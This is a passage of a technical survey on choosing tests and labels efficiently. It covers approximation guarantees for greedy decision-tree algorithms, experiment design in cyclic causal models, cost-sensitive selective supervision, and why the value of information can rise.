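When priors are unequal, the eliminated probability ends at 1 − p(h), which depends on the true hypothesis h, so there is no common goal value. Golovin and Krause solve this by adding p(h) to the objective, which then always ends at 1. Tests do not change the added term, so the expected gains and the greedy policy stay the same. The gap η becomes p_min, and their 2017 theorem gives a factor of (1 + ln(1/p_min))².

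The theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues does not cover this modified objective, whose value also depends on the unknown h. But for yes-or-no tests with equal prices, the squared bound follows from Dasgupta's older bound, which is at least as good because 4x is never larger than (1 + x)².

### Hypotheses with very small probabilities

A single hypothesis that almost never occurs can make a factor containing ln(1/p_min) very large. With 1,000 hypotheses, the least likely having probability 10⁻³⁰, Dasgupta's factor is 276. Priors that multiply many small terms together can easily produce probabilities this small.

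Kosaraju and colleagues found a simple remedy. In the version that Golovin and Krause use, the planner raises every prior probability below 1/m² to 1/m², rescales them all to sum to 1, and runs generalized binary search on the modified prior. Two facts show that this does little harm:

1. The raised hypotheses have a total modified probability of at most 1/m. A policy that eliminates at least one hypothesis with every test runs fewer than m tests, so the additional weight on these hypotheses adds less than one test to the best policy's average.
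2. Rescaling lowers the other probabilities by a factor of at most 1 + 1/m. The true average cost of any policy is therefore at most 1 + 1/m times its average under the modified prior.

The smallest modified probability is at least 1/(m² + m), so Dasgupta's bound gives a factor of 4 ln(m² + m) under the modified prior. In the example, the factor is 55 instead of 276. Under the true prior, the expected number of tests is then at most (1 + 1/m) × 55 × (OPT + 1), where OPT is the lowest possible expected number of tests.

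Unequal priors make the problem harder, and no algorithm can avoid this entirely. Li and colleagues prove that achieving an approximation factor below a certain constant fraction of log m is NP-hard, even if the likeliest hypothesis is only about m^r times as likely as the least likely one, for some fixed r between 0 and 1. When hypotheses are equally likely and tests have equal prices, the known hardness results only rule out factors below 4.

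### Optimal decision trees

The general version of this task is the optimal decision tree problem. Its input is a list of hypotheses with known probabilities, a list of tests with known costs, and a table of the outcome of each test under each hypothesis. Every leaf of the decision tree must contain exactly one hypothesis, and the goal is to find the tree with the lowest expected cost. A doctor with a table of diseases and symptoms faces this problem, and so does a biologist identifying a species from its features.

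Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that the problem is NP-hard. In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor noticeably below ln m unless P = NP. Several algorithms guarantee a factor within a constant multiple of ln m for any prices, probabilities and number of outcomes, but the earlier ones were complicated. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, estimate that the constants in those earlier guarantees were above 100.

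Zhuo and Nagarajan's own algorithm makes one change to generalized binary search. It counts hypotheses instead of adding up their prior probabilities:

1. If one hypothesis remains, return it.
2. For each test, compute the expected number of hypotheses that it would eliminate, using the current probabilities of its outcomes.
3. Run the test for which this number divided by the price is largest.
4. Remove the hypotheses that conflict with the outcome, and go back to step 1.

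They prove that its expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln m) times the lowest possible, for any prior. The proof cannot rely on adaptive submodularity, because when the prior is uneven, the number of hypotheses a test is expected to eliminate can rise after other results are seen, as in the earlier example with four causal graphs. Using that framework would also make the bound depend on p_min again, because Q/η is 1/p_min for Golovin and Krause's objective.

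The proof still follows the one by Al-Thani and colleagues, which compares the probabilities that the greedy and the best policy are still running after spending a given amount, but it needs a different way to show that the greedy policy makes good progress. Suppose V is the set of hypotheses that survive after the greedy policy has spent t. The argument follows a path from the root of the best policy's tree, always taking the branch that contains the most members of V, until the tests on the path have used up a fixed fraction of t. If several members of V remain together at the end, the best policy has not identified any of them yet either. If at most one remains, the tests on the path have separated it from the rest of V, so at least one of those tests must also give the greedy policy good progress relative to its cost.

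We measure that value by how a test on the path changes V. If the outcome is outside the largest group, the surviving group is no bigger than the largest one and does not overlap it, so the outcome eliminates at least half of V. The constant is 8 instead of 4 because the earlier proof could use the whole remaining distance, while this one can use only half.

Choosing the test that eliminates the most hypotheses on average can require more tests than generalized binary search, which splits the probability as evenly as possible. Suppose five hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every possible yes-or-no test is available at the same price. Generalized binary search first separates the likeliest hypothesis from the other four and needs 2.0 tests on average, which is optimal. The counting rule first separates the two likeliest from the other three, because this eliminates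 2.7 hypotheses on average instead of 2.5, and it needs 2.2 tests on average.

Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses a whole group of tests at a time, because there may be no single test that reduces the number of hypotheses much. The algorithm works as follows:

1. If one hypothesis remains, stop.
2. Find a cheap family of tests whose combined outcomes divide the remaining hypotheses into groups of at most about half their number.
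3. Run a test from this family and remove the hypotheses that conflict with its outcome.
4. If the number of survivors has fallen to about half of what it was in step 2, go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 3 with the next test in the family.

Step 2 is a covering problem in which each test covers the pairs of hypotheses it separates. A fast algorithm can find a family of tests whose cost is within a constant factor of the minimum, if the groups are allowed to be somewhat larger than half.

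To prove this, we follow a path from the root of the best tree, always taking the branch with the most hypotheses, until no branch keeps more than half of all the hypotheses. The tests on this path form the kind of family that step 2 looks for. Their total cost is at most the worst-case cost of the best tree. It is also at most twice the average cost, because more than half of the hypotheses pass through every test on the path. Each round of the algorithm therefore costs at most a constant times the optimum, and there are about log₂ m rounds.

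For equally likely hypotheses, Szyfelbein obtains a tree whose average cost is within a factor of 7.3 log₂ m of the lowest possible. The same tree's worst-case cost is within a factor of 3.65 log₂ m of the lowest possible. The following table compares the bounds for average cost, and its last column gives the factor for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses.

| Rule | Outcomes per test | Prices | Prior | Factor | Example |
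|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized binary search | two | any | equal | 1 + ln m | 7.9 |
| Generalized binary search | two | equal | any | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 27.7 |
| Largest expected gain per unit of cost | any | any | equal | 4(1 + ln(m − 1)) | 31.7 |
| Most hypotheses eliminated per unit of cost | any | any | any | 8(1 + ln m) | 63.5 |
| Families of tests | any | any | equal | 7.3 log₂ m | 73 |

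When the prior is uniform, the first four rows describe the same policy wherever their other conditions overlap. Some of these rows have larger factors because their proofs cover more cases, not because the policy performs worse.

### Greedy choice does better when the best tree is deep

Li and colleagues proved that, with m equally likely hypotheses and equally priced tests, the greedy policy needs on average at most c log m/log OPT times as many tests as the best tree, where OPT is the best tree's average and c is a constant. For yes-or-no tests, c is 6. If the best tree needs √m tests on average, the factor is 12 for any m. It is lower than ln m once OPT is above about 400.

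The proof starts from the fact that the average number of tests in a tree is the sum, over all its tests, of the probability of reaching each one. It then deals separately with two kinds of split in the greedy tree:

- In a fairly even split, the smaller branch has at least roughly 1/OPT of the probability. Each such split yields at least about (log OPT)/OPT bits of information. Identifying one of m hypotheses takes only log₂ m bits in total, so these splits contribute at most about OPT × log m/log OPT to the average.
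- In a very uneven split, the test removes only a small group. Li and colleagues sort these groups into about log m/log OPT levels by size. Within a level, the greedy policy is removing small groups one after another, which resembles the problem of minimizing the total value forgone over time. Greedy choice is within a factor of four of the optimum there, so each level contributes at most a constant times OPT.

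A tree of yes-or-no tests needs at least log₂ m tests on average, so the factor is at most a constant times log m/log log m. Kosaraju and colleagues had conjectured this bound in 1999. Li and colleagues also constructed problems in which the greedy policy is this much worse than the best tree, up to a constant.

They then used the bound to build a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. It first runs the greedy policy. If the resulting tree has a high average cost, the best tree must be deep and the greedy tree close to it, so the algorithm keeps the greedy tree. Otherwise, it finds the best upper part of the tree by brute force and repeats the procedure on what remains. For any fixed r between 0 and 1, the algorithm achieves an approximation factor of 9.01/r in roughly 2^(m^r) time.

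From this, Li and colleagues concluded that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, achieving a factor that grows with m, however slowly, is not NP-hard. In its standard form, the hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables in each clause can be true.

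That hypothesis is false. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describe them. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(n/√log n)) for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n.

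The conclusion of Li and colleagues needs a much weaker assumption than the standard hypothesis. If some growing factor were NP-hard to achieve, one could translate 3-SAT into a decision tree problem and solve it with the slower algorithm, letting r shrink towards zero as the problem grows. This would take time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Li and colleagues assume that no algorithm for 3-SAT is this fast. The new algorithms are far slower than this, since n/√log n eventually exceeds even n^0.99.

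*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), written after the refutation, proposes returning to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, which it states as the claim that no algorithm can decide every formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. The conclusion about decision trees also follows from this hypothesis. The bounds on the greedy policy do not depend on any such assumption.

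### Choosing experiments in systems with feedback

The hypotheses can also be causal structures, with experiments in place of labels. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* studies systems in which variables may influence each other in loops. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own independent noise, and at most one variable's noise is Gaussian.

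We can learn the equations of such a system from data collected without intervening, but not always which variable each equation determines. Suppose x affects y, y affects z, and z affects x. The data reveal three equations, one for each pair of variables. The equation linking x and y could determine y from x or x from y. Either choice fixes the direction of the other two equations, so there are two candidate graphs, with the loop running in opposite directions.

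In general, each candidate graph pairs every equation with one of the variables in it, and no two equations share a variable. An experiment sets one variable at random, independently of its usual causes, so that variable's equation no longer holds in the data. Seeing which equation is missing rules out every graph that pairs the variable with a different one. In the loop of three variables, one experiment on any of them is enough to identify the graph.

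Suppose N graphs remain, all equally likely, and a share p_i of them assign equation i to a given variable. An experiment on this variable eliminates N Σ p_i(1 − p_i) graphs on average. This is the expected gain for several outcomes, with graphs counted instead of probability. If 12 graphs remain and the variable has equation 1 in six of them, equation 2 in four and equation 3 in two, the experiment eliminates an average of 7.33 graphs.

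The number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the method estimates the shares from a random sample of pairings. With 10,000 uniform samples, the error in Σ p_i(1 − p_i) is below 0.045 with at least 99.99% probability, according to the paper's bound. The simulations with larger graphs used a faster sampler that does not draw all pairings with equal probability, so the bound does not strictly apply to those simulations.

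The simulations used 60 random graphs for each number of variables, with up to 40 variables in sparse graphs and up to 60 in dense ones. They counted the experiments needed to identify the whole graph when the equations were recovered without error. On average, the greedy policy needed fewer experiments than choosing variables at random or choosing the variable with the most possible equations. In sparse graphs, the number it needed was close to a lower limit, the smallest number of variables whose removal would break every loop. Computing that limit requires knowing the true graph.

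These results are much better than the theory guarantees. The paper's 63% guarantee applies to the number of graphs eliminated with a fixed number of experiments. The bound of Al-Thani and colleagues applies to identifying the graph completely, but with a million candidate graphs it only guarantees a factor of 59. This is no help with 40 variables, because 40 experiments are always enough.

Real data also contain estimation errors, which the theory leaves out. When the method had to estimate the equations from a limited number of observations, it still needed fewer experiments than the two simpler rules. Of 1,700 runs, 860 had a relative error below 5% in the estimated strengths of the causal effects, 275 had an error between 5% and 15%, and 470 (28%) had an error above 25%. These figures are less favourable than the paper's description of the recovered systems as highly accurate in the vast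 majority of runs.

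## Selective supervision: pricing each label

Kapoor and colleagues proposed selective supervision in 2007. It assigns a cost to mistakes as well as to labels, because finding the right hypothesis is worth paying for only if a wrong one would lead to costly mistakes.

### The net value of a label

Suppose software has to sort voice messages into business and personal calls. The owner first decides what each kind of error costs. R₁₂ is the cost of filing a business call as personal, and R₂₁ is the cost of filing a personal call as business. Correct classifications cost nothing. Labelling message i costs C_i, in the same currency. From the labels bought so far, the classifier gives each message a probability p_i of being a business call. The next label is chosen as follows:

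1. Add up the risk on the labelled messages, meaning the expected cost of the classifier's errors on them. This is J_L = Σ R₁₂(1 − p_i) over the business calls plus Σ R₂₁p_i over the personal calls.
2. Add up the risk on the unlabelled messages. If message i is really a business call with probability p*_i, its risk is R₁₂(1 − p_i)p*_i + R₂₁p_i(1 − p*_i). Nobody knows p*_i, so the method puts p_i in its place, which gives J_U = Σ (R₁₂ + R₂₁)p_i(1 − p_i).
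3. For each unlabelled message j, pretend that its label is "business", update the classifier and recompute the total risk, J^{j,+}. Then do the same for "personal" to get J^{j,−}.
4. Compute the net value of the label, which is the expected saving minus the price: VOI(j) = J_L + J_U − [p_j J^{j,+} + (1 − p_j)J^{j,−}] − C_j.
5. Buy the label with the highest net value and go back to step 1. Stop when no label has a positive net value.

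Counting errors on messages whose labels the owner already knows is useful because J_L and J_U together estimate the average cost per message, which applies to future messages of the same kind. The basic rule counts only the messages already collected. If the software will later sort 10,000 more, each label saves much more than the rule calculates, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the stopping rule should then account for the classifier's expected use and lifespan.

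### Three messages in dollars

Suppose there are three messages and each error costs $10. Message A already has the label "business". Labeling costs one cent per second of message, so message B, which lasts 30 seconds, costs $0.30 to label, and message C, which lasts 150 seconds, costs $1.50. The table gives each message's risk, with the probability that the message is a business call in brackets.

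| | A | B | C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.00 (0.90) | $4.80 (0.60) | $5.00 (0.50) | $10.80 |
| If B is business | $0.60 (0.94) | $2.00 (0.80) | $4.20 (0.70) | $6.80 |
| If B is personal | $1.60 (0.84) | $3.00 (0.30) | $3.20 (0.20) | $7.80 |
| If C is business | $0.50 (0.95) | $2.69 (0.84) | $2.00 (0.80) | $5.19 |
| If C is personal | $1.50 (0.85) | $4.61 (0.36) | $2.00 (0.20) | $8.11 |

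Labelling B leaves an expected risk of 0.6 × $6.80 + 0.4 × $7.80 = $7.20. This saves $3.60, for a net value of $3.30. Labelling C saves $4.15, but its net value is only $2.65 because the message takes longer to hear. The rule therefore selects B for labelling first.

If each error cost only $0.50, the savings would shrink to $0.18 and $0.21. Neither would cover the price of the label, so the rule would stop without buying anything. The rule can stop too early, because it looks only one label ahead.

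### What the risk formula gets wrong

The formula for the risk on unlabelled messages uses R₁₂ and R₂₁ only as a sum. Suppose that filing a business call as personal costs $1 and filing a personal call as business costs $10. The formula gives a risk of $0.99 both to a message that is 90% likely to be a business call and to one that is 10% likely. But the best choice is to file both as personal, at an expected cost of $0.90 for the first and $0.10 for the second.

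Unequal error costs can therefore affect the choice of label only through the labelled messages. This effect also disappears if the probabilities follow Bayes' rule exactly. A new label then leaves each message's probability unchanged on average, so the expected risk on the messages already labelled stays the same. For the newly labelled message, the expected risk again depends only on R₁₂ + R₂₁. In the example, B's label still saves exactly $3.60 if penalties of $1 and $19 replace the two $10 penalties.

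This conflicts with an example from Kapoor and colleagues in which the points form two crescents. When errors on one class cost ten times as much, the highest net values move to points near the boundary that probably belong to that class. The formulas would not produce this shift with exact probabilities, so it presumably comes from approximations in the calculation.

The formula also assumes that the owner guesses at random, since (R₁₂ + R₂₁)p(1 − p) is the expected cost of saying "business" with probability p. A sensible owner would instead always choose the option with the lower expected cost. With $10 errors and p = 0.9, random guessing costs $1.80 on average, while always saying "business" costs $1.

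As a result, a label can have a positive value without changing any decision. Suppose a message has p = 0.8, and labelling another message would move this to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability. The formula's risk falls from $3.20 to an average of $3.00. But the owner would still file the message as business at either probability, so the expected cost of filing it stays at $2.00. The label could still contribute to a later change of decision, so giving it a positive value is an advantage for a rule that looks only one label ahead.

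### The classifier and its quick update

The method needs a classifier that gives probabilities and can be updated quickly for each imagined label. Kapoor and colleagues use a Gaussian process classifier. In its simplest form, a list of numbers x describes each message, a list of weights w sets how much each number matters, and the sign of wᵀx determines the class. The classifier keeps a probability distribution over w instead of a single best estimate.

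The weights start with independent standard normal distributions. Each label t, which is +1 for business and −1 for personal, multiplies the distribution by Ψ(t·wᵀx), where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Weights that agree with the label become more likely. The result is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method approximates it by a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance Σ. The probability that a message is a business call is then

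p = Ψ(w̄ᵀx / √(xᵀΣx + 1)).

The term xᵀΣx measures how uncertain the classifier is about wᵀx. It tends to be large for messages unlike any labelled so far, and a large value moves p towards one half. A kernel computes similarities between messages as if they had many more features, which allows curved boundaries between the classes.

Expectation propagation, a standard way to fit the Gaussian, goes over all the labels repeatedly and takes time proportional to the cube of their number. The method would have to run it twice for every candidate, once for each possible label, so with 205 candidates it would need 410 runs before buying the first label.

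Kapoor and colleagues avoid this with assumed density filtering. They multiply the current Gaussian by the new factor Ψ(t·wᵀx) and replace the product with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The older labels need no further processing. For example, with a single weight and x = 1, a first "business" label raises the probability that an identical message is "business" from 50% to 66.8%, compared with an exact value of two thirds (66.7%).

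### The voicemail experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on 207 voice messages that one user had received over eight months. The classifier used features of the speech, such as pauses, pitch and speaking rate, and facts about the call, such as its time and whether it came from outside the organization. In three separate tasks, it predicted whether the caller was personally close to the user, whether the call came from a mobile phone, and whether it was urgent.

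Labels cost $0.01 per second of audio and each error cost $10. Each run started with one labelled message per class and added 20 labels. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with standard errors. Accuracy is measured on the messages still unlabelled, and total cost includes errors and labels.

| Task | Accuracy, net value | Accuracy, random | Total cost, net value | Total cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
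| Close caller | 72.9% ± 0.8 | 67.8% ± 1.1 | $518.50 ± 14.90 | $635.00 ± 20.80 |
| Mobile phone | 66.9% ± 1.0 | 63.0% ± 1.4 | $632.20 ± 19.50 | $727.60 ± 26.80 |
| Urgent | 53.2% ± 0.5 | 53.2% ± 0.6 | $899.50 ± 10.10 | $913.00 ± 12.70 |

Choosing labels by net value lowered the total cost by 18% for close callers and 13% for mobile phones, but made no significant difference for urgency. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the features did not separate urgent messages well from the rest, in which case no choice of 20 labels could have helped much.

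Kapoor and colleagues also compared the method with two other rules, neither of which considers prices. One labels the message whose probability is closest to one half, and the other labels the message expected to change the distribution over the weights the most. They report that net value did better than both in accuracy and cost, but they show this only in graphs for the first two tasks and give no numbers.

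The experiment barely tested the trade-off between errors and label prices. One error cost as much as labelling 1,000 seconds of audio, so the price of a typical label hardly mattered. For close callers, fewer errors on the 185 remaining messages account for about $94 of the $116.50 saved. Every run used exactly 20 purchased labels, so the experiment did not test the stopping rule either.

### Choosing labels by the error they should remove

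In 2001, Roy and McCallum's *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* had already described trying out each possible label before buying one, but its aim was to reduce errors, without prices. For every candidate document and every label it could have, the method retrains the classifier and estimates its future error on the rest of the pool. It then averages each document's estimates, weighted by the current label probabilities, and picks the document with the lowest average.

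They estimated error in two ways: as the average entropy of the predictions (log loss) and as the average probability that the most likely class is wrong (0/1 loss).

The retraining is fast because they used naive Bayes, a text classifier based on word counts, and adding a document changes only a few of the counts. Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident, so they averaged the predictions of three classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the labelled documents. Choosing a document usually took less than a second, while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label one.

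One task was to tell posts about computer graphics from posts about the X Window System. Starting from six labelled posts, the log-loss method reached 77.2% accuracy after 16 more labels. The strongest competing rule, which picks posts typical of the collection on which several classifiers disagree, needed 68. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the log-loss method needed 42 labels and the competing rule needed 70. In the easier task, nearly all of the first ten posts the log-loss method chose were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, which contain many useful words.

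But with 0/1 loss, the method did no better than random choice, and Roy and McCallum had no explanation. One possible reason is that 0/1 loss assumes the best decision for each document, and a single label rarely changes many of those decisions, so most candidates look almost worthless. With log loss, as with the p(1 − p) in selective supervision, a label also gets credit for making predictions more certain. If so, these measures of risk are better than 0/1 loss for a rule that looks one label ahead, even though they are less realistic.

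### Labels that could change a decision

A classifier can become more accurate without improving any decision. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost studied this problem in *Decision-centric Active Learning of Binary-Outcome Models* (2007), using data from a charity that asks for donations by post. They had proposed the basic method in a 2004 working paper, *Active Learning for Decision-Making*. A letter costs $0.68, about 5% of people respond, and the average gift is $15. Writing to someone who would give $15 is worthwhile if the probability of a response is at least 0.68/15, or 4.5%. Learning that this probability is 30% rather than 20% would improve the model but not change the decision.

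More accurate estimates can make decisions worse. Suppose the true probability is 6% and the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the estimate is correct on average, it falls below 4.5% and leads to the wrong decision 23% of the time. If it is three points too high on average, it leads to the wrong decision 1% of the time.

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost therefore prefer labels for people whose estimated probability is close to the threshold. They draw people at random, with weights proportional to 1/(0.001 + |f̂ − f_T|), where f̂ is the person's estimated probability and f_T is their threshold. Drawing at random makes the method less likely to use up its labels on near-identical or unusual cases. If every threshold is one half, the people with the most uncertain predictions get the largest weights.

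One experiment compared the decision method with a method designed to make the probabilities accurate everywhere. Both started with 2,000 known responses. To raise profits by 1.5%, the accuracy method needed more than 3,500 additional responses, while the decision method needed about 600, even though its probabilities were less accurate on average. The decision method's advantage depended on roughly accurate estimates of how much people would give. As the estimates got worse, its results fell towards those of random choice, and the accuracy method overtook it.

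The value of information would account for how much money is at stake, which closeness to the threshold does not measure. If two people's probabilities are each one percentage point from their thresholds, a wrong decision costs $0.15 on average for the one who would give $15 and $1 for the one who would give $100.

*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) defines the remaining uncertainty about a quantity z as the lowest expected loss that any action a can achieve, min_a 𝔼[ℓ(z, a)]. The best next label leaves the least uncertainty on average. Finding it usually requires solving a separate optimization problem for each possible label, but the paper shows that there is a simple formula when the loss is a weighted Bregman divergence. Bregman divergences include squared error and log loss, and the weights make some outcomes count more than others.

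For weighted squared error, w(z)(z − a)², the best action is a weighted average of the possible values of z, and the remaining uncertainty is the average weight times the weighted variance. This measure distinguishes the two messages that selective supervision treated alike. If z is 1 for a business call and 0 for a personal call, with weights of 1 and 10, the uncertainty is 0.47 for the message that is 90% likely to be a business call and 0.10 for the message that is 10% likely to be one.

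In one test, Huang and colleagues estimated a curve from 3 initial points and 25 chosen ones, over 25 runs. One rule targeted ordinary squared error, and the other gave much more weight to places where the curve was high.

| Rule for choosing points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Targets squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| Targets weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

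Each rule did best on its own target, and the weighted rule did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error. Misstating the costs can therefore cancel all the benefit of choosing labels carefully. The simple formula applies when the best action is an average, such as a forecast, but not when it is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to post a letter.

*Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that minimize a total cost, such as choosing a delivery route when some road costs are unknown. If every route uses the same bridge, its toll cannot affect the choice, so there is no reason to learn it. The method measures only combinations of costs that could change which solution is best, and it stops once the best solution is certain.

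### Net value or value per dollar

Selective supervision ranks labels by the saving minus the price, whereas the greedy policies in the earlier guarantees divide the expected gain by the price. The two rankings can differ. Suppose one label saves $10 and costs $5, while ten others each save $3 and cost $0.50. The first has the higher net value, $5 against $2.50. But a $5 budget buys either that label or all ten others, which together save $30 if their savings add up. Dividing by the price is therefore better when the budget is tight. A buyer can use that ratio to choose the next label and stop when no remaining label would save more than its price.

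Attenberg, Melville and colleagues, in *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, favour expected improvement per unit of cost over uncertainty per unit of cost, because uncertainty need not be proportional to any benefit. They also warn that all such calculations estimate the benefit from the labels bought so far, which may not represent the cases the classifier will meet because the rule selected them. Kapoor and colleagues note that risk is hard to estimate with very few labels, which makes an early decision to stop especially unreliable.

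Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested the effect of prices by giving responses random prices between $1 and $5. For the same spending, dividing each weight by the price led to higher profits than ignoring prices.

Sometimes the seller sets the price of a label. In *How to Purchase Labels?*, Huang and Pinson (2025) consider an analyst who knows the features of many houses but must buy their sale prices from different owners. The analyst will pay φ for each unit of improvement in the model. If label j should improve the model by l_j and its owner wants at least η_j, the purchase makes sense when φl_j ≥ η_j. This is the stopping rule of selective supervision applied to each label separately.

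The analyst and the seller would both accept any price between η_j and φl_j. The analyst keeps the whole net value at the lower end, and the seller keeps it at the upper end. The basic model treats the improvements from different labels as additive, so an analyst who uses it can overpay for several labels that provide much the same information.

### Annotators who differ in price and reliability

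Huang and colleagues recount that in 2005 Margineantu added label prices that vary between examples, and that in 2008 Donmez and Carbonell studied how to choose between imperfect sources of labels.

A cheap annotator's mistakes can cost more than the error rate suggests. In the three-message example, a correct label for B lowers the risk on C by $1.20 on average. If the annotator is right only 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent of everything else, the saving on C falls to $0.42, about a third as much.

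Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, divide the work between a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. Each item gets an uncertainty score. The fast model labels items below a first threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the first and a second threshold, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, the method does the following:

1. Obtain human labels for a random part of a calibration set.
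2. For each pair of thresholds, estimate the error rate and add a margin for sampling error.
3. Keep the pairs for which the result is at most the permitted error rate ε.
4. Choose the cheapest of these pairs.

If the margin is valid, the error rate on new items of the same kind stays within ε with a probability chosen in advance. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method cost 78.5% less than using only experts and kept the error rate below 5%. These results assume that the human labels are correct. Unlike selective supervision, which chooses the labels that would most improve a classifier, the method aims to label every item while limiting the error rate.

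When machine labels are cheap enough, buying many of them can be better than choosing a few human labels carefully, so a pricing rule should cover both. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four language models to detect hate speech on TikTok. The 530 human labels used for active learning cost $44, about 8 cents each, while about 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29, about a tenth of a cent each. Training on the machine labels gave clearly better results for three of the four models and similar results for the other.

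### Old cases or new tests

A doctor who is unsure about a patient can order another test or improve the database of past cases behind the diagnosis. Kapoor and Horvitz put both options in one budget. For every missing piece of information d, whether a label or feature of a past case or a feature of the current one, they compute

[H(t*|D) − 𝔼 H(t*|D, d)] / C(d).

Here t* is the unknown diagnosis, D is everything known so far, H is entropy and C(d) is the price. The rule picks the item with the largest reduction in uncertainty per unit of cost. It does not require a dollar value for a wrong diagnosis, but without one we cannot judge whether the next item is worth its price.

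To compare the options, the model has to predict how a new fact about a past patient would change the current patient's diagnosis. Kapoor and Horvitz therefore average over all plausible values of the model's parameters instead of fixing them after training. The new fact changes which values are plausible, and so changes the prediction for the current patient.

They tested the method on artificial data, on lymph-node samples from 48 people and on the voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives. In each test, a quarter of the data or less was missing at the start, and they averaged the results over ten random splits. The combined rule reached high accuracy at a lower cost than rules that could buy information only about past cases or only about new ones. On the lymph-node data, however, rules that bought labels for past cases eventually did about as well, because those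 labels were the most informative data to buy.

The artificial data contain another case of features that are useful only together. Seven of the 14 features are random bits, and each of the other seven is the label multiplied by one of those bits. A random bit therefore gives no information about the label until the corresponding product is known.

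## Why the value of information can rise

The net-value rule of Kapoor and colleagues stops when no single label is worth its price. This is safe if a test's expected gain never rises as earlier results come in. Each test in a longer plan would then gain at most what it would gain now, so if no test is worth its price now, no plan is either. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, make this argument for a series of signals of the same kind. But the value of information for a decision often rises, and a rule that looks only one test ahead may then stop before running any tests.

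### Two bits that have to agree

An extreme case is the earlier diagnosis that depends on whether two yes-or-no measurements agree. Assuming the measurements are independent fair bits, a wrong decision costs $1,000, and each test costs $10, reading one bit leaves the chance of choosing correctly at 1/2, so it is worth nothing by itself. Reading the second bit after the first raises that chance to 1, which is worth $500 on average. The one-step rule never reads the first bit, although reading both would save an average of $500 for $20.

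### A test that cannot change the choice

Gains can also rise when every test is informative by itself. Suppose a doctor has to choose between drugs A and B, and A is the right one with probability 0.7. Each test points to the right drug 65% of the time, and the errors of different tests are independent. A wrong choice again costs $1,000.

The first test points to B with probability 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.44. If it does, the probability that A is right falls to 0.245/0.44, or about 0.557. If the test points to A, the probability rises to 0.813. The doctor prescribes A either way, so the test is worth nothing.

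Now suppose the first test has pointed to B. If the second test also points to B, the probability that A is right falls to 0.404, and the doctor should switch to B. If the second test points to A, the probability returns to 0.7. So the doctor should prescribe whichever the second test points to, which is right with probability 0.650. Without the second test, the doctor would prescribe A and be right with probability 0.557. The expected gain from a test has risen from $0 to $93, so the value of this decision is not adaptive submodular.

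At $10 per test, the one-step rule stops before the first test. A better plan is to run one test and add a second only if the first points to B. This plan costs $14.40 on average and reduces the expected cost of errors by 0.44 × $93, or $41, for a net value of $26.60. The p(1 − p) formula in selective supervision would avoid the mistake here, because under that formula a more certain prediction has value even when the decision stays the same, and the first test is worth about $32.

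### Why a little information may be worth nothing

A more accurate test could have changed the doctor's choice immediately. If a single test is right with probability q, then q must be above 0.7 for following the test to be better than always prescribing A. The test is worth nothing up to that accuracy, and its value rises by $10 for each percentage point above it. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the general reason. When only a few actions are worth considering, each is best for a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the belief inside the same range is worthless.

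Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can also have no marginal value when actions vary continuously. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. It assumes finitely many states of the world and signals. As the amount of information increases from zero, the signal probabilities must change smoothly, and the best action must change continuously from what it would be without information.

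Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the probability that a fair coin landed heads, and the loss is the squared error. A signal that is right with probability 0.5 + θ moves the best estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 + θ or 0.5 − θ and reduces the expected loss by θ². A signal with 60% accuracy therefore reduces it by 0.01, and one with 70% accuracy reduces it by 0.04. The gain is roughly the product of the change in belief and the change in action, and a little information changes both only slightly.

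Unless the information is useless, its returns must then increase over some range. Its value is therefore not concave, and demand for it can jump when the price changes. Suppose a seller charges the doctor a fixed price for each percentage point of accuracy above 50%. At $5 per point, a perfect test costs $250 and is worth $300, so the doctor buys it. At $7 per point, the doctor does best to buy nothing, and there is no price per point at which the doctor would choose a moderately accurate test.

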